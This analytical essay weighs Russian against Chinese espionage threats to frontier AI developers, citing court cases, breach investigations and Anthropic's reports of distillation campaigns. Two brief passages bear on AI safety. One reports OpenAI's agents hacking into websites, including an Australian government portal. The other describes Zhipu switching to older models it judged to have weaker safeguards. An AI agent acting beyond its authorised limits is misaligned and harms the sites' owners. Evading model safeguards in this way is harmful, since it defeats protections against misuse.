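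The gap is widest in AI, according to KCSI. Russia can't buy the most advanced chips, and its domestic production is 13 times smaller than China's and 33 times smaller than that of the United States. Its AI research capacity is 20 to 30 times smaller than either country's, and its best university ranks 213th in the world for AI research output. Researchers have left, investment is low, and Western scientists avoid Russian institutions. Unlike China, which can train competitive models despite American restrictions, Russia can't train frontier models at all. KCSI concludes that theft has become "not merely convenient but essential", and adds that digital theft is easy because a model, unlike chips or machine tools, can be copied without smuggling.

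The argument gives good grounds for thinking Russia has a motive, since a country that could train its own leading models would have less reason to take someone else's. It gives weaker grounds for thinking that motive would lead to theft. All of KCSI's recent examples involve Russian operators using AI that was already available to them. The GRU's APT28 sent queries to a Chinese open-weight model. Russian state hackers used Google's Gemini to research targets and write malicious code, and others used ChatGPT to develop malware. None of these cases involved stealing a model from its developer. If the Russian services can get this much from public products, theft does not look essential, at least for the purposes KCSI describes.

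The claim that copying is easy also holds only for open-weight models, whose weights are available to download. A closed model's weights are stored on systems run by the developer or its cloud provider, and a thief has to break in and copy them out unnoticed. The SVR has broken into well-defended companies before and may be able to do this, but it would be harder than downloading an open-weight model.

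The concerns in KCSI's conclusion are mostly about how technology is used. It predicts that Russia will lag in innovation and exploit what others build, and it advises defenders to focus less on who has the best technology than on who does the most damage with it. Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that the SVR would break into a lab.

### The European warnings of 2026

In May 2026 three senior European intelligence officials told the Associated Press that Russia's services had become more aggressive in stealing Western technology and defence secrets. Burrows (2026), in *Russian spies are more aggressively trying to steal Western technology*, reported that the services were setting up fake companies, recruiting middlemen and using hackers. Christoffer Wedelin, deputy head of operations at the Swedish Security Service, said that the Russians "really know what they need", which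 sounds much like the old system of requests. He also said that all of Russia's security and intelligence services were helping, which would include the SVR, though he did not say what it contributes.

One of the officials said that in Sweden Russia is after the defence industry, research on the country's most advanced weapons, such as the Gripen fighter jet, and civilian camera and laser technology that could go into Russian weapons. It also wants machine tools and factory equipment. Juha Martelius, who heads Finland's Security and Intelligence Service, named space, quantum, Arctic and marine technology, sanctioned computer technology, and software updates for machine tools. He said that Russia needs space technology "right now". Neither official listed AI among the things Russia wants. The third official, Kaupo Rosin of the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, talked about Russia's economy,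 which he thought could reach a financial crisis towards the end of the year if Western pressure continued.

This seems to count against the second view as far as AI labs are concerned. Russia is fighting a long war and is short of things its factories and weapons need. But other intelligence chiefs might have given a different list, because officials warn about the secrets their own companies hold. Sweden builds the Gripen fighter, Finland has long experience with ships and ice, and no frontier lab has its headquarters in either country. A warning from an American agency would be better evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI, and the American agencies that described the SVR's targets in 2024 included technology companies.

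The economic trouble Rosin described makes stolen technology more attractive, because research is expensive, but it also leaves less money for the engineers and computers needed to use a stolen model.

Wedelin also said that the Russians no longer care as much about whether an attack is traced back to them, and so take greater risks. He was talking about an attempt to destroy a Swedish power plant, which is very different from the quiet work the FBI and its partners attribute to the SVR. But if the SVR has become as careless about discovery as the people who attacked the plant, the risk of being noticed would do less to deter it from copying a lab's weights.

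### Which labs and which people

A service that wanted AI for its own sake would look for people at the lab with the best technology who train the models, run the chip clusters or write the training code. Some of the most useful might be former employees. The Dutch officer's sources included people who had left the high-tech sector. A company has little control over what former employees remember and sell, though it can check which files current ones copy.

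The Soviet preference for finished hardware suggests that the weights of a strong model would be a high priority for theft. But the military customers who seem to matter most to Russia now would probably rank a general-purpose chatbot below parts for drones and missiles. They might want a smaller model that recognises targets or steers a vehicle, which many firms other than frontier developers make.

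Naryshkin's description of the work suggests a more modest kind of theft. If the purpose is to help the state decide which research to fund, an SVR officer needs to learn what the labs have discovered and what they plan to try next. A few well-placed researchers could tell him that over several years. This would cost the service little and would not require Russia to have advanced chips, and the labs might never notice the theft.

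## The view that China, not Russia, is the main spying threat to AI developers

Someone could accept either account of what the SVR wants and still think that AI developers should worry mainly about China. Chinese companies compete with the American labs and could turn a stolen design or a copied model into a product. A Google engineer has already stolen AI secrets while setting up a company in China, and Anthropic has accused seven Chinese companies of copying what its models can do. Nobody has publicly shown that Russia stole anything from a frontier developer.

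### The engineer who took Google's designs

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. They described the chips Google designs for AI, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. A reader could learn a lot from them about how Google trains and runs large models, but the department doesn't mention model weights in its description.

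Ding wanted the material for business. By mid-2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document from November 2023 in which the company claimed experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said Ding had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China promoting the company, so that he would seem to be at the office.

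At trial, the Google engineer's lawyer argued that the documents didn't meet the legal definition of a trade secret, and that Google and the prosecutors were turning company rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In January 2026 the jury found the engineer guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires knowing or intending that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

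On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven of Ding's espionage convictions, less than seven months after he was convicted. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the judge did so because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had pointed to his application to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach the international level in computing power. But he applied in late 2023, and the ruling concerned what he knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was copying the files.

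Ding's convictions for stealing trade secrets stand, although he is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Judge Chhabria sentenced him on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months didn't reflect how serious the theft was. The US government has continued to treat the case as a matter of foreign policy, and in October it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

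The case is often described as Chinese spying. A Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished in October 2026 says that Ding was convicted of stealing the material and "giving the material to China", and doesn't mention the August ruling. The surviving convictions establish that an employee of a leading AI developer stole its designs, and the evidence at trial tied the theft to his plans for a Chinese company. The convictions don't establish that the Chinese state asked for or received the designs. People who see China as the main threat can fairly reply that Google lost the same designs whether or not the Chinese state was involved.

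### Distillation by Chinese companies

Distillation is an ordinary technique when a developer uses it on its own models or with permission. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using it secretly on Claude through fake accounts, although Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. It made its first accusations in February 2026, and in September it reported that it had since disrupted further campaigns by seven companies. The table covers the five for which it published counts. An exchange is one request and the model's reply.

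| Company | Exchanges counted by Anthropic | Period | What the company did, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | Got Claude to write out its reasoning and used the results to train three versions of its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | Secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and used saved replies for training |
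| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | Passed some users' requests to Claude and collected its reasoning |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Collected Claude's reasoning and had Claude clean it up for training its GLM models |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude to produce training data |

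Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic has measured, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Alibaba also used Claude as an assistant in its own AI research, for example to help build the environments in which it trains models. There are no counts for SenseTime or MiniMax. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to collect customers' conversations.

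Anthropic is accusing its competitors, and outsiders can't inspect the logs behind these accusations. It also has a commercial interest in presenting its rivals' progress as copying. The exchange counts don't measure how much ability the companies gained, and they mix different uses. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. Still, the copying may have mattered a good deal, since Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can add significant ability with fewer exchanges than these companies gathered.

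The campaigns were not espionage in the usual sense. The companies used models that anyone in a permitted country could pay for, and Anthropic saw no attempts on its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. Anthropic reported no break-ins or theft of model weights, and it attributes the campaigns to companies, not to the Chinese government or its intelligence services.

The campaigns are still evidence of strong demand, since seven companies used fake accounts, shell companies or resold conversations to get American AI. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, a newer Anthropic model, and gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. If the labs closed all these routes, some companies might train their models without such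 help, and others might look for an insider like Ding. Anthropic's account doesn't show which would be more common.

### How American intelligence ranks the two countries

Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, presented the intelligence agencies' latest annual threat assessment to the Senate on 18 March 2026. According to her office's news release, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), she said that China and Russia "present the most persistent and active threats" in hacking. On AI she named only China, which she called the most capable competitor and said was trying to replace the United States as the world leader by 2030. She discussed Russia mostly as a military danger.

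The written assessment seems to separate China and Russia more clearly. According to The Cyber Express, a trade publication, the agencies consider China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American government, private-sector and infrastructure networks. They describe Russia as using hacking alongside sabotage and disinformation to put pressure on its opponents without open war. The Cyber Express also reports that the assessment distinguishes countries by role and doesn't rank them by severity, so placing China above Russia is partly the reader's conclusion.

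Gabbard did not compare the two countries' theft of technology, which is the comparison an AI developer would most want. The strongest competitor isn't necessarily the worst thief, because a country with good labs can do more with stolen research but also needs it less. The argument that China is the main threat therefore needs evidence that Chinese organisations steal, and the Ding case and the distillation campaigns provide some. Microsoft's warnings to its customers also support the argument. IT companies received a much larger share of the warnings about Chinese state hackers than of those about Russian ones, although most IT companies are nothing like an AI lab.

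### Who collects, and who can use the result

The strongest reason to put China first is that stolen AI technology would be more useful there than in Russia. Ding's files described how to build an AI supercomputer, and they would be most useful to a company that could get the chips, hire the engineers and find customers. A Chinese start-up could hope to do all of this. The files would be much less useful in Russia, given the shortages KCSI describes.

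Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) quotes the American assessment of China's strengths, most of which would also help the country exploit stolen technology: a large pool of talent, extensive data and government funding. In China, the people who want a technology can also collect it themselves. Alibaba's engineers knew what their models did badly, so they could ask Claude for material on exactly those tasks. A company that collects for itself avoids the committees of the Soviet system and can see within weeks whether the material helped.

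Employees can also steal technology on their own initiative. Chinese talent programmes offer government support to people who bring skills to China, and some applicants have brought stolen technology. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced* describes how Gong, who worked for an American military contractor, stole trade secrets and travelled to China to seek talent-programme money for a type of chip. His applications pointed out the chip's uses in radar and missile navigation. Gong and Ding both sought backers themselves, so nobody had to recruit them the way an SVR officer recruits a source.

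Chinese state hacking also runs partly through companies. In 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned a Wuhan firm that it called a front for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, according to IBNS's *US Treasury sanctions China-linked hackers for targeting American critical infrastructure* (2024). The Treasury has also sanctioned Shanghai Heiying, a cybersecurity company that it says employed many hackers backed by China. Neither case is evidence about whether China spies on AI developers.

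The line between company and state is less firm in China than this suggests. Lieutenant General James Adams, who directs the US military's Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress in 2026 that Beijing has made it a priority to move technology and resources in both directions between the military and civilian sectors (*Statement by Director, Defense Intelligence Agency*). A model that a company improved by copying Claude could therefore end up in military use even if no spy had asked for it. In one small example, Anthropic found that Moonshot had passed a user's requests to Claude. The user, who Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, believed he was using Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse camera footage of one person.

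China also has better access to insiders. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, according to the article in Mint. Some Trump administration officials regard the employment of Chinese nationals at these companies as a security weakness. Their employment gives China an opportunity to spy, but it is very weak evidence that any particular employee is a spy. The China Initiative, a Justice Department programme from Trump's first term, brought a series of mostly failed prosecutions against American academics of Chinese origin, according to The Wire China. Rights groups criticised it, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022. A lab that treated its Chinese staff as suspects could drive away people it needs and still miss a thief of another nationality.

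Investigators who expect Chinese theft will also find more of it. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage cases, told The Wire China that Ding's behaviour was similar to other cases but more blatant, because he openly advertised Google's software in China. A more discreet engineer might have gone unnoticed, whether working for China or Russia.

Russia also has private collectors. In February 2026 the State Department imposed the first sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a US law against the theft of trade secrets, and the target was Russian. According to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), the sanctions named Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Matrix, which trades as Operation Zero, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions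 Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* describes the business as the theft and resale of American cyber tools. So there is a Russian market for at least one kind of stolen American software, and buyers don't need a data centre to use hacking tools.

| | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Catching up with American labs and selling rival products; the state wants to lead the world in AI | Political intelligence, and technology for the war and for industry |
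| Who collects | Companies, employees with business plans, state services and the private firms that work for them | The SVR, GRU and FSB, with help from middlemen and brokers |
| Who would use the result | AI companies, and the military and police who use their models | Officials, the armed forces and arms makers; no company able to train a frontier model, according to KCSI |
| Access to insiders | Large numbers of Chinese nationals at American labs; government money for people who bring technology | Fewer officers under diplomatic cover since the expulsions; a network of sources in the Dutch high-tech sector until 2020 |
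| Known acts against AI developers | Ding's theft from Google, with no proven role for the state; distillation by seven companies, according to Anthropic | No publicly known theft; hackers associated with Midnight Blizzard used Claude as a tool against other targets |

### Whether Russia gains from Chinese copying

If China shared what its companies take, Russia would have even less reason to approach the labs itself. Adams wrote that Chinese defence firms have supplied crucial dual-use components to Russia's arms industry, and that Moscow will very likely expand its partnerships with China, Iran and North Korea over the next year, probably including technology sharing. He also expects mistrust and competing aims to keep causing friction among the four countries. This evidence is about technology in general and doesn't show that stolen AI has reached Russia.

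There is firmer evidence that people working for the Russian state use Chinese models. KCSI reported that the GRU's hackers had queried one. Among the requests that DeepSeek secretly passed to Claude, Anthropic found some from an IT operator who was working with data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence, and who presumably thought he was using DeepSeek. If distillation made the Chinese models better, as Anthropic believes, then Russian users benefit from it whether or not anyone in Beijing intends them to. But using those models doesn't give Russia the weights of the American models or any knowledge of how the labs made them.

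### Why second place may not mean a small risk

Even if China is plainly the bigger threat, a lab would learn little from that about how dangerous the SVR is. Nearly all the evidence for ranking China first concerns people copying technology to sell it. If the SVR mainly wants to know what the labs' executives tell governments, a count of exchanges with Claude is irrelevant to the threat it poses.

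Developers can also notice distillation and insider theft more easily than someone quietly reading their email. Distillation on the scale that Anthropic describes has to go through the developer's own product, where the developer can count the requests. Ding left a trail of uploads and told investors what he had. Someone reading a lab's email would leave much less evidence, and the SVR's hackers work hard to stay hidden. China could still be targeting AI developers far more than Russia is, but the published record would make the gap look wider than it is.

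The Russian operation that Anthropic uncovered gives a better idea of what the SVR might want from a technology company. The hackers, whom Anthropic associates with Midnight Blizzard, mainly went after Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, but they also repeatedly targeted drone technology. They copied the mailboxes of at least two drone component makers and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They then spent several days taking the system apart to learn its design, parts and suppliers, and the details of an unannounced product. Anthropic thought they were particularly interested in software for military drone control and AI vision.

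This was fairly plainly a theft of AI technology. If Anthropic has identified the hackers correctly, they belong to a group that governments consider part of the SVR, and the theft weakens any claim that the service leaves stealing technology to others. But the victims made equipment for the war in Ukraine, and the hackers wanted specific things that could soon be useful. A lab's work for a defence ministry or a list of its military customers might fit that description.

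A Chinese competitor and the SVR could target different people at the same lab, since the competitor would probably ignore the staff who handle government contracts.

Russia's weaker access to insiders may also matter less than it once did. Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's counterintelligence division, has said that foreign services and their proxies now recruit people online by posing as consulting firms, sometimes with AI-generated staff. They ask first for a harmless research paper and later for company secrets. Steptoe, the law firm that summarised his remarks, doesn't say which countries he meant. But a service that has lost hundreds of diplomats has an obvious reason to recruit this way, since it doesn't require a diplomatic post in San Francisco.

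The labs don't seem to see China as the only spying threat. According to the article in Mint, OpenAI has warned its staff about strangers who offer them money, eavesdrop in cafés or try to seduce them. One story it tells them is set in Russia, where a foreign service sent three people in turn to a US diplomat's hotel room. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged a Saudi employee of OpenAI with trying to record audio through a device hidden behind a television in a company conference room. His lawyer said the allegations were out of character and pointed out that prosecutors had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign state.

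Whatever the truth of that case, a microphone in a conference room picks up conversations, which would help a spy learn what a company is planning or what a government has told it. It would be almost useless for stealing model weights. Anthropic's measures against distillation, such as blocking suspicious accounts and hiding the model's full reasoning, would not have found the microphone, and they wouldn't keep the SVR out of an executive's mailbox.

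## What AI developers know about governments and about Russian spies

The SVR has used technology companies as an indirect route to political secrets before. After two of its best-documented operations, companies it had broken into described what the hackers had searched for. Much of it concerned the companies' government customers or what the companies knew about the SVR. AI labs now hold some of both kinds of information.

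### What the SVR searched for at FireEye and Microsoft

The table's dates and victim counts for SolarWinds come from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, and from Claims Journal (2021), which reported the White House's figures. Those for the later break-in at Microsoft come from Microsoft (2024) and from CISA's *ED 24-02* (2024), an emergency order to US government agencies.

| | SolarWinds | Microsoft's email |
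|---|---|---|
| Start | Tampered updates went out from late March 2020; the hackers may have been inside SolarWinds since January 2019 | Late November 2023 |
| Discovery | November 2020, about eight months after the first tampered updates | 12 January 2024, after about seven weeks |
| Exposed | Nearly 18,000 customers | Microsoft, and anyone who had written to the accounts the hackers read |
| Known victims | Nine US agencies and about 100 companies, according to the White House; fewer than 100 customers in all, according to SolarWinds | Microsoft, and an undisclosed number of US agencies whose mail the hackers took |

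The SVR then broke into only about a hundred of the exposed customers. GAO says these customers had high intelligence value and that the main purpose was espionage.

FireEye, an American cybersecurity company, was among them and was the first to notice. In late November 2020 its staff investigated an odd alert about an employee's account, and on 8 December the company announced the attack. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, wrote that the attacker "primarily sought information related to certain government customers" (Fortune, 2020). *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (2021), his testimony to Congress, describes the hackers as going after specific information and people "as if following collection requirements".

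That sounds like the Soviet system, in which the KGB worked from lists that other people drew up. But Mandia inferred the requirements from the hackers' behaviour, and a security company that has just been hacked has a reason to call its attackers exceptionally disciplined. His remark about government customers is more useful, because FireEye also had technology worth stealing. The hackers did take some of it, the tools FireEye uses to test its customers' defences, but by February 2021 the company had seen no sign that anyone had used them.

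The SolarWinds hackers also broke into Microsoft and got into its source code, the instructions from which a company builds its software. They opened the first file in late November 2020, and Microsoft noticed in December. Microsoft (2020) said the account they used could read the code but not change it, so they couldn't tamper with Microsoft's products as they had with SolarWinds'.

Microsoft (2021) reported in its final account of the investigation that the hackers had downloaded some of the code for three products: its cloud service Azure, its email software Exchange, and Intune, which companies use to manage their devices. The hackers' search terms suggested that they were looking for passwords and keys, and in nearly every collection of code they opened, they viewed only a few files that a search had turned up. They never reached all the code for any product, which someone trying to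 copy it would want. Microsoft's checks found no working passwords or keys. An SVR team that copied a lab's code might likewise be looking for a way to reach the lab's customers.

In the 2023 break-in, Midnight Blizzard's hackers read the email of some of Microsoft's senior leaders and security and legal staff. Microsoft's investigation indicated that they were at first looking for information about Midnight Blizzard itself.

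In January 2024 Microsoft said it had no evidence that the hackers had reached its source code or AI systems. By March it had found them using the stolen email to get into some source code and internal systems. Microsoft (2024), which reported this, did not discuss AI. So in this case the SVR had access to a major AI supplier and, as far as anyone has said, targeted other things.

The SVR's hackers also took correspondence between Microsoft and civilian federal agencies, including some messages in which customers had sent Microsoft passwords or keys. CISA (2024) published its order on 11 April and warned that other organisations might also have had mail stolen. According to MSSP Alert, CISA did not disclose how many agencies were affected.

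CISA told the agencies to work out by the end of April what they had written to the affected accounts. Most of the messages were presumably about software and contracts, and much of the order deals with replacing the stolen passwords. But the SVR got the messages from the company, without breaking into the agencies. An AI lab that corresponds with the same agencies would offer the SVR a similar opportunity.

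### Which labs work for the US government

Microsoft had decades of government business for the SVR to read about. The labs have had far less, but their government business is growing quickly. In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, maker of the Grok models. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept, an American news site, obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to military intelligence, and the prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the department's classified networks.

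The Defense Department has since designated Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic had insisted on terms that would bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said on 10 September 2026 that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, two to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), published on 20 November, reports no ruling on the request.

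Anthropic still works for much of the civilian government. The company says about 500 American federal, state and local bodies use Claude (Business Today, *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*, 2026). The rest of the table draws on Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

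| Company | Known government work in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Classified military systems; the Defense Department's unclassified portal, GenAI.mil; cyber-defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| xAI | Maven, a military system supplied by Palantir; GenAI.mil |
| Google | GenAI.mil, where its Gemini models arrived before the others; the July 2025 contract |
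| Anthropic | Federal, state and local civilian bodies, including sensitive but unclassified work; no longer a Defense Department supplier |

These are mostly contracts with the armed forces. Any contracts the labs have with civilian intelligence agencies such as the CIA would be harder for outsiders to discover. But at least one intelligence agency deals directly with AI developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, runs voluntary tests of advanced models under an executive order of June 2026.

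An SVR officer who wanted the developer closest to the US military would now start with OpenAI. If the number of government offices a developer works with mattered more, the officer would have good reason to look at Anthropic, despite its dispute with the Pentagon.

### What Moscow could learn from a lab's files

The labs' military contracts would themselves be useful to Russian intelligence. The Intercept's copies are heavily redacted, but the labs hold the full versions. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A foreign army would like to know which requests the Americans didn't want it to refuse. Biddle also describes engineers at the labs working closely with the military, so their ordinary messages might show what the armed forces were trying to do and what wasn't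 working.

Records of how officials use the models could be more revealing. An official who asks a chatbot to summarise a sanctions proposal or compare two negotiating texts shows what their office is working on. Anthropic reports that use of Claude in federal civilian agencies grew about twentyfold in a year, though nobody outside the company has verified this. How long a lab keeps such records, and who can open them, depends on contracts that are mostly not public. Under some contracts, the lab may keep almost nothing.

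Officials may also use the products privately. One told Vincent that they pay for Claude and can do in 20 minutes at home what would take four hours on government systems. The official was complaining about slow tools and did not admit to taking government work home. But saving that much time is tempting, and the safeguards in a government contract would not cover a personal account.

The labs also deal with the White House. In September 2026 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside audits. Trump has also created a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead the American push in AI, Business Today reports, and in September he hosted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for dinner during the Pentagon dispute. Each of these probably left notes, drafts and briefings at the companies. Those records would help the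 SVR judge how far the US government intends to restrain its AI companies and how much restraint the companies would accept.

Unpublished test results also matter because a lab learns what a new model can do, including how well it can hack, before any government does. The security weaknesses that models find in other people's software are valuable to a spy too, but for different purposes.

The talks between the United States and China are the clearest example of something the Russian government would want to know about but cannot learn by taking part. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry called the channel "bilateral", according to The Straits Times'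 *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the two countries expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

No published account includes Russia in the US-China AI talks. Even Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russia's state news service, describes them as a matter for two countries. The day before, Sputnik reported that China was in contact with Russia and the United States about a possible summit of all three, but nothing links that separate meeting to the AI dialogue.

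Russia could ask Beijing, its partner, what the United States and China discussed, but Beijing would choose what to share. If the two countries were quietly agreeing on how each would treat a military use of AI, for example, Russia would have good reason to want a second source.

It is less clear that a lab could provide one. The companies don't appear to be taking part in the negotiations, but some of the incidents under discussion involve them, such as OpenAI's agents hacking into websites, including an Australian government data portal. American negotiators would find it hard to prepare without asking the labs what happened and what their models can do. The questions alone would give anyone who read them some idea of what Washington planned to raise.

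Some lab staff have also worked in government. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's strategic work on national security, was previously deputy chief of staff to the US defence secretary. In November she publicly advised caution about what the United States tells China and what it can expect to hear in return. Former officials at labs know both the companies and the government, so their conversations are more interesting to a foreign intelligence service than those of most engineers.

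A spy who obtained all this might still learn little of value. Stephen Wu, a fund manager, told the news agency AFP that the real questions about the incident channel are how the text defines an "incident", which could include the theft of a model, and who sits at each end. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If the talks achieve little, there will be fewer secrets worth stealing, but a government left out of them can't know that in advance.

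### What labs know about Russian hackers

The hackers who searched Microsoft's email for their own group's name were protecting their operations, which neither the political view nor the technology view fully explains. An intelligence service that learns which of its methods investigators have noticed can drop those and keep the rest. Until recently, AI labs had little information of this kind, but hackers now use AI models in their work, and the labs see some of them doing so.

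Anthropic gave the best public example in September 2026, when it reported that a group it associates with Midnight Blizzard had used Claude in a hacking campaign. By examining how the group used Claude, Anthropic learned the online handle of one Russian-speaking operator, the tools the group had built, and how the group rebuilt them when security software detected them. It also identified more than 20 organisations that the group had attacked, scouted or included in its plans.

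A company that investigates a break-in mostly sees what the hackers did to one victim, usually after the event, but a lab whose model the hackers use as an assistant can sometimes see what they plan to do next, including whom they plan to target. The SVR would want to know how much of this information Anthropic had kept and understood, so that it could decide which operations to abandon.

Anthropic published much of what it found, so the SVR doesn't need to break in to learn that Anthropic was watching. The unpublished details would be more useful to the SVR. Anthropic's report leaves open how the company first noticed the group, whether it is still watching related accounts, and exactly what it passed to the authorities. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, also notes that Anthropic gives no overall figures for the misuse it detects.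 Those figures would help a hacker decide whether it was safe to keep using Claude.

The company also words its attribution cautiously, saying only that it is "consistent with" public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard. The SVR presumably knows whether the hackers were its own, but it may not know whether Anthropic's analysts are more certain in private or what evidence convinced them.

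The value of these files depends partly on what companies choose to publish. David Agranovich, a former Russia director at the US National Security Council who now works at Google, pointed out that the public knows about the campaign only because Anthropic investigated it. He warned that companies will stop sharing such findings unless someone encourages or requires them to continue. The SVR would then have to steal information that it can now read in public reports.

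The SVR would probably look for information about itself at other companies before AI labs, however. Microsoft has tracked the group for years across its customers' systems, and security companies investigate break-ins for a living. A lab sees only the hackers who use its models, and its knowledge would soon be out of date if they moved to a model on their own computers, where no company can watch them.

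Still, this motive adds the small team that investigates misuse to the list of likely targets. An officer who wanted to know how Anthropic caught his colleagues would look for that team and its correspondence with the FBI or other agencies, not for policy staff or model researchers. At Microsoft, the hackers read the email of both security staff and senior leaders.

### Why not go straight to the agencies?

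The US government knows most of what a lab knows about it, and in more detail. The SVR has also broken into government systems directly, including those of nine federal agencies in the SolarWinds operation. In December 2026, American officials suspected hackers tied to China of breaching several agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Beijing routinely denies such allegations. If hackers can reach networks like those, a lab's second-hand knowledge seems to be of little value to them.

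The most secret work may also be inaccessible from the lab's offices. Vincent reports that the Pentagon uses commercial models on both classified and unclassified systems, and that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between the two. When a model runs on a classified network, officers' questions to it presumably stay there. According to Adevărul, Claude reportedly played a part in the January 2026 operation in which American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Someone who broke into Anthropic's ordinary email would probably have found nothing about the plan, but might have found the contract, the names of the staff who supported it, and complaints about what the model refused to do.

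CISA's order in the Microsoft case covered only civilian agencies, because the law does not let CISA issue such orders for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or national security systems. So the order does not show either way whether the hackers also took mail between Microsoft and the military.

An AI company is nevertheless a better target than a government agency in several ways, first because it works with many governments. OpenAI works on cyber defence with the Pentagon, Germany, two Asian governments and an EU agency, and no ministry in Berlin or Tokyo can see what the others have asked for. To collect the same information from the customers, the SVR would need a separate operation in each capital. When it stole from Microsoft, it got letters from several agencies out of one company's mailboxes.

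There is little evidence for the common claim that companies are easier to break into than governments. The Khaleej Times article also covers a Financial Times report that unspecified security reviews found Anthropic's and OpenAI's models still vulnerable to sophisticated attacks by state-backed hackers. Even if the reviews are right, the labs may be no easier to break into than government departments. Anthropic said the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had carried out the reviews without access to its systems.

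In the SolarWinds breach, if anything, a company did better than the government. Hackers were inside federal agencies for months before FireEye, a security company they had also breached, found them. Of the 23 civilian agencies that gave GAO information, six said they could not produce enough records to work out what had happened on their networks. FireEye's expertise made it a harder target than most companies, and an AI lab might well do worse. But CISA, the American agency that helps others defend themselves, has since lost staff to job cuts and has had no Senate-confirmed head for nearly two years.

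A better argument is that AI developers are themselves parties to negotiations over AI policy. Before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public in February 2026, someone reading the Pentagon's mail could have learned what the department was demanding, but would have needed Anthropic's mail to learn whether the company would give way. Anthropic's decision determined which company's model the American military would be using by the autumn. The same would hold for any future deal over testing, exporting or releasing a model, where the government's plans depend on what a few executives will agree to.

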